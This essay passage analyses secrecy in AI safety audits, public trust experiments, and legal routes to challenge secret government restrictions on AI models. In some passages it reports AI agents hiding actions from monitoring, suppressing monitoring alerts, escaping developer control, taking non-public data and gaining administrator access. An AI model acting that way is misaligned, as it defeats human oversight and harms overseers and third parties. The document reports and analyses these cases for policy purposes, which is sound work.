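Suppose METR and Redwood had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system under such a rule, with a 90-day limit. OpenAI would have received the full report in private, as it did. After 90 days, an independent tester would have checked the repairs. If the hole that let agents hide their actions was still open, the public would have learned that a serious hole existed and that OpenAI had not closed it in time. The actual pilot included no such test, so no one could have decided whether to tell the public.

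## What secrecy and disclosure do to public trust

A closed inspection system can make an industry safer and still leave the public suspicious of it. The organisations that asked Trump to publish the White House's testing framework predicted that secrecy would lower public trust, and redacted audits could have the same effect. For that to happen, people must learn that someone has withheld information, suspect a bad motive, and trust the auditor, the developer or the government less as a result. No published study appears to have measured this for AI safety audits. The evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, such as a plane crash, school rules and covert operations, and is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

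### Whether people notice the secrecy

Many people trust or distrust a regulator without knowing what it does. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, asked 1,546 Dutch adults about three regulators. For the financial regulator, the AFM, 63% agreed with the statement "I trust that the AFM carries out its task well", but only 28% said they had a reasonably good idea of what it does, so at least 35% trusted it without claiming to know what it does. People this unfamiliar with a regulator are unlikely to know which of its reports are secret, and AI evaluators such as METR are probably less well known than the AFM.

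Opinion polls on AI have a similar limitation as evidence about secrecy. A respondent who says she distrusts AI companies may be worried about her job and have never heard of an audit. A large majority in favour of independent testing would show that people want the tests, but not that they would trust a company less if the results stayed private. To measure the effect of secrecy, a pollster would have to tell some respondents about it and compare their trust in companies with that of respondents who were not told.

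In *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, Ripamonti (2024) asked 103 American adults to rate eight fictional city departments each. Participants were told whether a department disclosed "very limited" information or "a lot" about its finances, public meetings and performance, but they didn't see the information itself. They found the more open departments more trustworthy, and openness about performance made a substantial difference.

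Two earlier experiments found no such benefit. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) told Americans about general transparency measures, such as the Freedom of Information Act. This slightly lowered their view of the government's trustworthiness in the first experiment and had no significant effect in the second. One possible explanation is that a law covering every agency doesn't show whether a particular agency is being open. Ripamonti's participants could also compare eight departments side by side, which made differences in openness easy to notice. The public rarely sees two developers' audits described side by side.

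### Redactions and the suspicion of a cover-up

The closest test of a redacted audit is *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016), which reports two experiments on beliefs about an air crash. TWA Flight 800 exploded after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but some people believe that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and that the government covered it up. The experiments had 2,524 and 2,515 participants from an online work site. One group read three official documents about the crash. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so that they seemed redacted but contained the same text. A control group read old recipes.

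In the second experiment, participants who saw the boxes also learned that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security. The table gives the share of each group that leaned towards the conspiracy theory.

| What participants read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 26% | 29% |
| Documents with black boxes | 24% | 24% (with a security reason) |
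| The same documents without boxes | 18% | 20% |

In the first experiment, the boxes raised average belief in the conspiracy by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations. Belief was still significantly higher with the boxes in the second experiment, so giving a security reason for them did not remove the suspicion. The reason may have reduced the suspicion, but the experiments can't show whether it did, because they took place 15 months apart and nobody in the second one saw the boxes without the reason.

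The redacted documents did not make people more suspicious than the recipes did, and in the second experiment they made people less suspicious. The study therefore gives a developer choosing between a redacted audit report and no report little reason to publish nothing. However, the control group read only that official documents existed, not that they were secret. People who learn that a whole report is secret might react worse than people who see part of it.

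The redaction boxes had a larger effect on whether participants thought the government was hiding the cause than on whether they thought it had investigated thoroughly. If the same is true of AI audits, a developer's redactions may damage trust in the developer more than trust in the auditor. This is only a guess, because the government in the crash experiments was both investigator and censor.

Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions to have a larger effect, because they also remove information. But Flight 800 was already the subject of a well-known conspiracy theory, and the documents were meant to refute it. A reader with no prior suspicion of M's developer might not be much concerned by a few blacked-out passages.

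### Which reasons for secrecy people accept

People tolerate secrecy more for some reasons than for others. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, gave American adults different justifications for negotiating an international agreement in secret. They generally disliked secrecy, but found it more acceptable when it made an agreement more likely or protected sensitive information than when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

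This suggests that the public would accept removing a jailbreak from an audit report more readily than removing an embarrassing failure rate. But a developer that removes the failure rate will probably cite security or trade secrets as the reason. Participants in an experiment cannot check the reason they are given, and neither can most readers of a redacted report.

Explaining a decision may matter more to public trust than revealing the discussions behind it. *Open procedures and public legitimacy* distinguishes transparency in rationale (the decision and the facts and reasons for it) from transparency in process (the deliberations). de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) compared the two in experiments about decisions in a school. People were more willing to accept how a closed-door decision was made if they were given careful reasons afterwards. Opening the whole process improved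 on this only when the discussion came close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument. An auditor might therefore gain more acceptance by explaining her verdict than by publishing every exchange with the developer, since some exchanges would fall short of that ideal.

People may also care less about secrecy once they know how things turned out. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick described foreign conflicts to Americans and varied whether their government had kept its involvement secret from them. According to Stanford IRiSS's summary of the project, participants had only a weak preference for openness, and it became insignificant when they learned the results of the policy. This finding is less reassuring for AI safety, where success often means that a disaster didn't happen. The public can't easily tell whether M's safeguards prevented an attack or nobody tried one.

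Secrecy can make information more convincing. *The Secrecy Heuristic* describes three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, participants gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they rated government documents higher in quality when the documents were secret. The researchers wrote in The New York Times that people rate identical information as more accurate and reliable when it is labeled "secret."

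These results are compatible with the Flight 800 experiments. Readers can take a secret label as a sign that an insider thought the information was valuable, and a blacked-out passage as a sign that an insider doesn't want them to see it. An audit summary could benefit from the first effect if it mentioned "classified testing" and had no visible gaps. A company that wanted only to be trusted would therefore have a reason to hide its redactions.

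### When disclosure lowers trust

Disclosure does not reliably raise trust. Ripamonti reviewed 46 studies of government transparency and excluded 19 because they asked the same people about both transparency and trust without correcting for the bias this creates. A cheerful person may rate her government as both open and trustworthy even if neither opinion affects the other. About nine in ten of the excluded studies had found that transparency raised trust. Of the 27 that remained, ten found a positive effect, eight a mixed one, six a negative one and three none. The 14 experiments among them had similar results, with five finding a positive effect.

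Several of the experiments with results unfavourable to openness are relevant to audits. In the Netherlands, people who read more of a local council's deliberations trusted the council less. In Sweden, information on how officials set priorities in health care lowered trust in the health service, while similar information on traffic safety had no effect. Among Irish participants who read detailed results of their government's handling of the pandemic, those who already trusted the government trusted it more, and those who didn't trusted it less. A detailed audit of M might likewise reassure people who already trust the developer and confirm the fears of those who don't.

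Trust also depends on what is disclosed. *Transparency and Trust in Government* (2019) reports an experiment in Argentina in which people who learned that the government was exceeding its promises gained more trust in it than people who learned that it was falling short. Ripamonti describes a Dutch experiment in which people trusted the government less after reading a slightly balanced message about its environmental results than after reading a purely positive one. People may therefore trust an auditor who mentions M's weaknesses less than one who leaves them out.

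The Dutch study of regulators had a more encouraging result. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues gave some participants only a general description of a regulator. Others also read how the regulator gave a school, care provider or financial firm that broke the rules a second chance, and later penalised it. Those who read about the case trusted the education and health regulators more, but the difference for the financial regulator was not significant. Overall, the differences between the groups explained only about 2% of the variation in trust.

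Part of the gain may have come from the regulator's strictness, since participants generally approved of the penalties more than of the second chances. Every story ended with a penalty, so the study didn't test what happens when a regulator discloses that it let an offender off. Three of the six authors also worked for the regulators in the experiment, as the paper discloses.

*Transparency and trust*, which covers three other experiments, calls transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that having it doesn't raise trust, but people who are disappointed by how open a government is may trust it less. If this applies to AI developers, promising full openness and then publishing a heavily redacted report could be worse for trust than making a modest promise and keeping it. OpenAI took this risk when Altman promised "employee-like access" and the company then agreed to much narrower terms.

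### Explanations of automated decisions

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* compares explanations with access more directly, using two automated decisions, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanations did more for trust than access did. FORRT's replication atlas, in an entry with the same title, lists a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues with mixed results. The replication confirmed that explanations increase trust, but found that access mattered too.

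In an audit, access resembles letting outside experts see the evidence, and an explanation resembles a clear summary. A developer could take the original study as a reason to publish only the summary. The replication weakens that argument, and both studies measured only how trustworthy people found a decision.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the second with 1,005 participants, in which any form of explanation increased trust in a police algorithm's recommendations. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a well-written audit summary could increase trust even if it told readers nothing about the quality of the audit.

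### Well-placed trust

These experiments mostly measure whether people trust more or less. O'Neill thinks this is the wrong measure, because trust is good only when it is deserved. If the Dutch council deliberated badly, citizens who lost trust in it after reading the record had learned something true. Transparency might therefore have succeeded where Ripamonti's review reports a negative result and failed where it reports a positive one.

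Suppose M's developer publishes one sentence from an audit: "Independent experts found the model's safeguards adequate." If the auditor spent six months inside the company, a reader who believes the sentence is right to do so, but only by luck, because her trust doesn't depend on how good the audit was. She would have believed the same sentence if the auditor had spent two days testing one product.

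Suppose ten developers publish this sentence, and seven of the audits were thorough. Someone who trusts all ten is misled three times, and someone who trusts none wrongly rejects seven good audits. O'Neill counts both as mistakes. If each developer also had to publish how long the audit took, what the auditor could see and who paid her, readers might identify two of the three poor audits. Total trust would then fall, but a larger share of it would go to thorough audits.

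The main difficulty is that most people can't judge an audit even with those facts. O'Neill has also worried that experts who must justify themselves to the public will offer reasons that sound good instead of their real ones. An auditor who knows journalists will read her report might choose an easily understood test over a better one.

However, a lay reader can ask whether anyone competent and independent has seen the technical evidence and was free to object, instead of assessing it herself. This is a reason to give the evidence to outside experts, or to someone who certifies the redactions, even if the public version has no measurable effect on trust. It also means a developer can't defend a vague summary by showing that people find it reassuring.

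### How to test the effect of secret audits

An experiment could measure both the amount of trust and how well placed it is. Participants would read that an outside auditor found M's safeguards against cyberattacks adequate. The researchers would vary what came with this conclusion:

| Group | What participants read after the conclusion |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing more |
| B | A notice that the developer removed passages from the report |
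| C | The same notice, with a security reason |
| D | The same notice, and whether an independent reader certified that the redactions were justified and did not affect the conclusion |
| E | The passages themselves, which describe how the auditor did her work |

Comparing groups A and B would show how learning of the redactions affects trust, and comparing B and C would show whether giving a reason for them helps. In groups D and E, half the participants would read about a thorough audit and half about a poor one, which the independent reader would refuse to certify. The text for groups A to C would be the same for either audit, so those groups don't need the split and their trust can't be well placed.

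The study would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

If redactions have the same effect as in the first Flight 800 experiment, d is 0.15 and each group needs about 700 people. Splitting D and E in two makes seven groups, so the study needs about 4,900 people. If a security reason removes only half of the effect, the difference between B and C is 0.075, and those two groups need about 2,800 people each.

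Participants would rate the auditor, the developer and the government separately, since a redaction might reduce trust in one and not the others. The questions should be specific, such as "How likely is it that this auditor would report a serious fault in M?" The researchers should wait until after these ratings to ask participants why they think the developer removed the passages, because asking earlier could make them suspicious.

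Suppose group A gives the auditor a trust rating of 5 out of 7. In group D, participants give her 5.5 when the independent reader certifies the redactions and 3.5 when he refuses. By O'Neill's standard, certification has worked, because people now trust the good audit more than the bad one. A developer might still conclude that it had backfired, because average trust in D is only 4.5.

The experiment would still make everyone read the notice, whereas most people will never open an audit report. Researchers could partly address this by surveying the public before and after a developer publishes a real redacted report. Before telling respondents about the audit or the redactions, they would ask whether respondents had heard of the audit and whether they knew that anything was missing from the report.

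## How a decision can be challenged when its grounds are secret

To overturn a secret decision, a person has to know that it was made, what the reasons were and what evidence supported them. She also needs a chance to answer, and someone who did not make the decision to judge her answer.

Suppose a government tester reports that M can break into power stations, and officials restrict it. The tester made a mistake: he ran M with its filters off, and customers only ever get it with the filters on. The developer could clear this up in an afternoon, but only if it has all five things:

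- **Notice.** If officials quietly drop M from a list of approved models, the developer may not realise that there is anything to dispute.
- **Reasons.** If they announce the restriction without explaining it, the developer may spend weeks proving that M can't help anyone make a biological weapon.
- **Evidence.** If they explain the concern but withhold the test record, the developer will know that the argument is about hacking but not that the filters were off.
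- **A chance to answer.** If they release the record but accept no reply, the developer can see the mistake and still can't get it corrected.
- **An independent decider.** If the tester handles the appeal, he will be judging his own work.

### The developer, the customer and the public

A restricted developer is in the best position to bring a challenge, because it knows about the restriction, has a lot to lose and can afford lawyers. In June 2026 Anthropic had notice and a chance to argue. But the Commerce Department did not explain its concern in its letter, and it also decided whether to lift the export controls it had imposed. RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5* reports that the company rushed to Washington to negotiate. Tom Brown, a co-founder, reportedly took over the talks from Amodei, whom the administration had targeted for his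 views on AI safety and his support for Kamala Harris. A developer's challenge should be decided on its technical merits, whoever presents it.

A customer that loses access to a model usually receives no decision addressed to it. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980). Officials had decided to stop paying for care at a nursing home, and the residents, who might have had to move, wanted a hearing first. The court held that they had no right to one because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that lost Fable 5 would probably face the same objection. It could complain to Anthropic under its contract, but Anthropic would reply that it had obeyed the law.

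Customers may need time to adjust to a decision more than they need the evidence behind it. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's products in March 2026, it gave its own offices 180 days to remove them. Users of Fable 5, by contrast, lost access to it on the day the government's letter arrived.

A member of the public who thinks officials wrongly cleared M is in the weakest position. She receives no decision to appeal, and the developer has no reason to object. American federal courts also require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury of her own, and a risk she shares with everyone else is usually not enough. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued anyway in November, asking for a halt to further AI development, but their suit is against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, not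 the officials who review models.

### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

The leading American case on secret grounds involves Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners. In March 2012 it bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace that had other foreign-owned turbines nearby. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had submitted a 25-page notice, answered questions and given officials a presentation, but by its account nobody had told it what the concern was.

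In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (Henderson, 2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had violated Ralls's constitutional right to due process. Before the president acted, officials should have told the company what they intended to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Ralls's presentation to officials was not enough, because the company could not address concerns it didn't know about. The government's interest in national security justified withholding only the classified evidence. Ralls did not have to show that its reply would have changed the president's mind.

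The case went back to a lower court, where the judge ordered CFIUS to disclose the unclassified material, accept a written rebuttal and then send the president an updated recommendation (Wiley, *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*). CFIUS handed over 3,487 pages in November 2014 (vLex, *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*). Ralls had seen none of this evidence before the lawsuit. CFIUS claimed executive privilege, the right to keep certain internal deliberations confidential, over parts of only two documents.

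The law firm Morgan Lewis called the holding very narrow. A company still can't see or rebut classified evidence, and it can't ask a court to decide whether it is a threat. If the decisive fact is classified, the company could read all 3,487 pages without learning it. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* adds that Ralls was unusual because it had already completed its purchase, so it had property to lose. An AI developer with a model on sale could make a similar argument, since valid contracts count as property. An organisation that officials left off a list of trusted partners would struggle to do so, because it never had access.

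The June letter to Anthropic would probably have failed the Ralls standard once the emergency had passed. Anthropic later described the reported jailbreak in a public post, which suggests that much of the evidence was not classified. Officials could still have acted before sharing that evidence, since Henderson cited an earlier terrorism case in which the court left a restriction in place while the government disclosed its unclassified evidence.

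### Closed hearings and the gist

British courts go further than Ralls by letting a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, read some of the secret evidence and argue on the challenger's behalf. The judge excludes the challenger and her own lawyers from the closed hearing. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with her without permission.

The main British ruling is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009). Three men were under control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects, and the government relied heavily on evidence they couldn't see. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, followed a European Court of Human Rights judgment from earlier that year and held that each man must learn enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. Lawyers call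 this minimum the gist. The government could keep its sources and the details secret, but it could not rely on an allegation without disclosing the gist.

The duty to disclose the gist of a secret case has limits. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance brought a discrimination claim. The UK Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to give him the gist of its secret evidence, because he had less at stake than a man under a control order. European Union law has a similar duty. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), Britain had refused on security grounds to readmit a man with French and Algerian nationality. The EU's Court of Justice held that officials must always tell such a person the essence of the grounds, but may withhold evidence where state security strictly requires it.

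Closed hearings can also turn out to be unnecessary. The UK Supreme Court held its first one in the Bank Mellat case, at the Treasury's request, and concluded afterwards that the secret judgment contained nothing that could have affected its reasoning.

A special advocate for M's developer would be a lawyer, so he might also struggle to understand the technical evidence. Suppose he reads the secret test record and sees a setting called "policy layer: null". An engineer at the company could tell him that the filters were off, but he would not be allowed to ask her. He would need his own cleared technical adviser, and few people outside the developers and the government know these systems well enough. Giving the developer the gist of the evidence would help more. If officials told the developer that M had failed a hacking test on 1 March with a particular configuration, its engineers could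 work out that the filters had been off.

### The Houston teachers' scores

Trade secrets can block a challenge as effectively as classification. From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software compared the progress of each teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its margin of error. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest rating. The district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

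SAS would not show its algorithms to the teachers or even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, and he still could not reproduce the scores. Because the software compared teachers with one another, a mistake in one score could affect all the others. The district told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis and other teachers' results might change.

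In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), nine teachers and their union sued the district for denying them a fair procedure, and a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim. He relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. A general description of the method wasn't enough for the controllers, who needed to test the samples themselves, and the teachers likewise needed a way to check their own scores. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. He wrote that if a public body can't make a high-stakes decision fairly with a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

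The ruling was a limited win for the teachers. It came before any trial, and the judge dismissed their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to judge teachers. In his view, governments may use "blunt tools" as long as people can check that the tools worked as intended. Education Week (2017) reported in October that the case had ended in a settlement. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

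If a government restricted M because of a private evaluator's secret test, the developer could likewise argue that officials must either let someone check the result or stop relying on it. An independent tester could rerun the test in confidence, so the questions would not have to be published. SAS's customers never arranged such a check. The argument would not help a biologist whom M's developer refused access, because the constitutional duty binds governments and not private companies.

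### Which restrictions of 2026 reached a court

Anthropic took one of its disputes with the government to court in 2026. It appears to have settled the other, over the June export controls, in private, and there is no public sign that it sued. OpenAI agreed to the limit on GPT-5.6, so that restriction didn't reach a court either.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the written findings under one of them, including that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a Californian court set aside the one made under the statute that required sabotage or subversion by an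 adversary. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's due process claim, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Henderson, who wrote the Ralls opinion, dissented, but her dissent concerned the meaning of the statute. By October one designation was in force and a permanent injunction blocked the other, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic could at least argue about written findings and a named statute.

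The June dispute over export controls ended without a court deciding whether the government can use them to shut down a model that runs on an American company's own servers. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the letter ending the controls referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

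Anthropic had good reason to negotiate. In the Pentagon dispute, the appeals court denied its request for emergency relief on 8 April. That was 36 days after the formal designation, twice as long as the export controls lasted. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review, so the company would have relied mainly on constitutional arguments like Ralls's.

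A company can still challenge a restriction in court after it ends. The first CFIUS orders against Ralls expired within weeks, but Judge Henderson allowed the company to challenge them because such orders are always short and Ralls might face another. Anthropic could make the same argument about the June directive, citing the right the department reserved. But a company may not want to sue the people who will decide whether to approve its next model.

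### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some technical findings classified. She would judge the White House's framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
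3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

She proposes that a review should end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons tied to published standards. If they reached no decision in time, the developer could go ahead with the release. A restricted developer would receive an explanation of the evidence with narrow redactions, a list of steps that would end the restriction, and an appeal to a different authority. Officials who failed to report on their work would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and continued failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it.

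Under the closed list, officials could still have asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but they would have had to call it a limited deployment and write down why.

Urgent threats are harder to handle, especially if a model is released by default when the review deadline passes. Suppose testers discover on day 29 of a 30-day review that M can disable water pumps. De Mooy would let officials continue the restriction if they invoke a defined legal power. The executive order creates no such power, and export controls are a clumsy substitute because they depend on the user's nationality. Congress would have to create a better one. A developer might also hand over documents late and wait for the deadline to pass, so the clock should stop whenever officials are waiting for the developer. With those two changes, release by default seems right, because without it officials lose nothing by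 leaving a file unread.

Written reasons need not delay the response to an emergency. Officials could restrict M at once, send a page of reasons within 48 hours and let the restriction lapse after two weeks unless someone else renews it.

Officials can sometimes explain a restriction without revealing the classified source behind it. Suppose an informant tells them that a criminal gang has a jailbreak for M. Once a government tester has reproduced the jailbreak, officials can describe it to the developer without mentioning the informant. This is harder when the restriction is based on the source's information itself, such as a report that the gang plans to attack on Friday. Officials could then brief the developer's employees who have security clearance. Anthropic may well have such employees, since it was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. A small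 developer with no cleared staff would need a special advocate.

An exporter can appeal within the Commerce Department but, because of the 2018 Act, has little chance to go to court afterwards. De Mooy therefore overstates exporters' protection by describing written reasons and an appeal as minimum rights that companies have in every other regulated field, including export controls. An appeal to a separate authority would give AI developers more protection than exporters have now. That authority would also need some independence from the White House, whose offices made the request about GPT-5.6.

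### What California's suit brought out

A state attorney general can sue on behalf of people who couldn't bring a case themselves. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered the community at large.

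California's complaint against OpenAI says the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state argues that this is more than the company or outside researchers had disclosed, according to Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control*, which is not a strong source. The complaint also alleges that agents took non-public data from Australian government websites and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

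The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack could hardly have produced that total, because OpenAI had helped to set its scope. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and the company can't replace the questions in a subpoena with more convenient ones. As the case proceeds, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath, including some who would have been reluctant to approach an embedded evaluator.

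No court has ruled on these allegations. The 80 cases are OpenAI's own count, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and it is unclear what the company counted as losing control. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports.

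Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This may lead other developers to publish less. The state could reduce this effect by treating voluntary disclosure as a reason for lower penalties, while still pursuing misleading statements in full.

Lawsuits are also slow and usually come after the harm. Judges often let companies keep sensitive records out of the public file, and a settlement could end the case before much more becomes public. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the public than the penalty. Even then, the court would judge the company's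 conduct and statements, not whether it had put a particular model in the right risk class.

### A restriction notice that a developer could answer

The earlier example of the water pumps can show what an adequate notice might contain. Suppose officials restrict M on the day testers find that it can break into the pump-control program, and send the developer this notice, in outline:

| Part | What the notice tells the developer | What officials remove |
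|---|---|---|
| Decision | From 6 p.m. today, only listed users may run M with its coding tools. Everything else stays available. | Nothing |
| Authority | The statute and section, and the name of the responsible official | Nothing |
| Standard | M must not give much more help with attacks on critical infrastructure than models already on sale | Nothing |
| Reasons | On 1 March, M wrote a working attack on a pump-control program in 7 of 20 attempts. The testers split the request across several conversations. | The program's name, in the copy for general staff |
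| Evidence | The version of M, the filter settings, the transcripts and the results for two rival models | The prompts, except for named engineers, until 30 days after a fix |
| Secret evidence | Officials also have an intelligence report that someone may be planning an attack. It affected the timing of the restriction but not the finding about M. | The report itself, which a special advocate may read |
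| Reply | The developer may answer in writing within 5 days. A panel that took no part in the decision will rule within 10. | Nothing |
| End | The restriction ends when the method fails in 300 new attempts, or after 30 days unless a different official renews it with fresh reasons | The exact prompts for the new attempts |

The developer could answer this notice by showing that the testers had used an old version of M or had switched off a filter. It might instead show that rival models do equally well on the same task, as Anthropic did in June, in which case M doesn't meet the standard for a restriction. Or it might accept the finding, repair the filter and ask for the new test. If the method then failed 300 times in a row, officials could be 95% confident that it works less than about 1% of the time.

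The intelligence report is the only part that the developer can't answer itself. The notice reduces this disadvantage by disclosing what the report is about and how much depended on it. If officials later admitted that the finding about M also rested on the report, they would have to give the developer the gist of the report.

Customers would get a shorter version with the decision, the functions affected, the date of the next ruling and any precautions they should take. The public could read the same version, along with the standard and a general statement of the reasons. When officials clear a model, it would also help to publish a similar notice with the standard and the result. A researcher who thought the clearance was a mistake would then know which finding to test, even if no court would hear her case.
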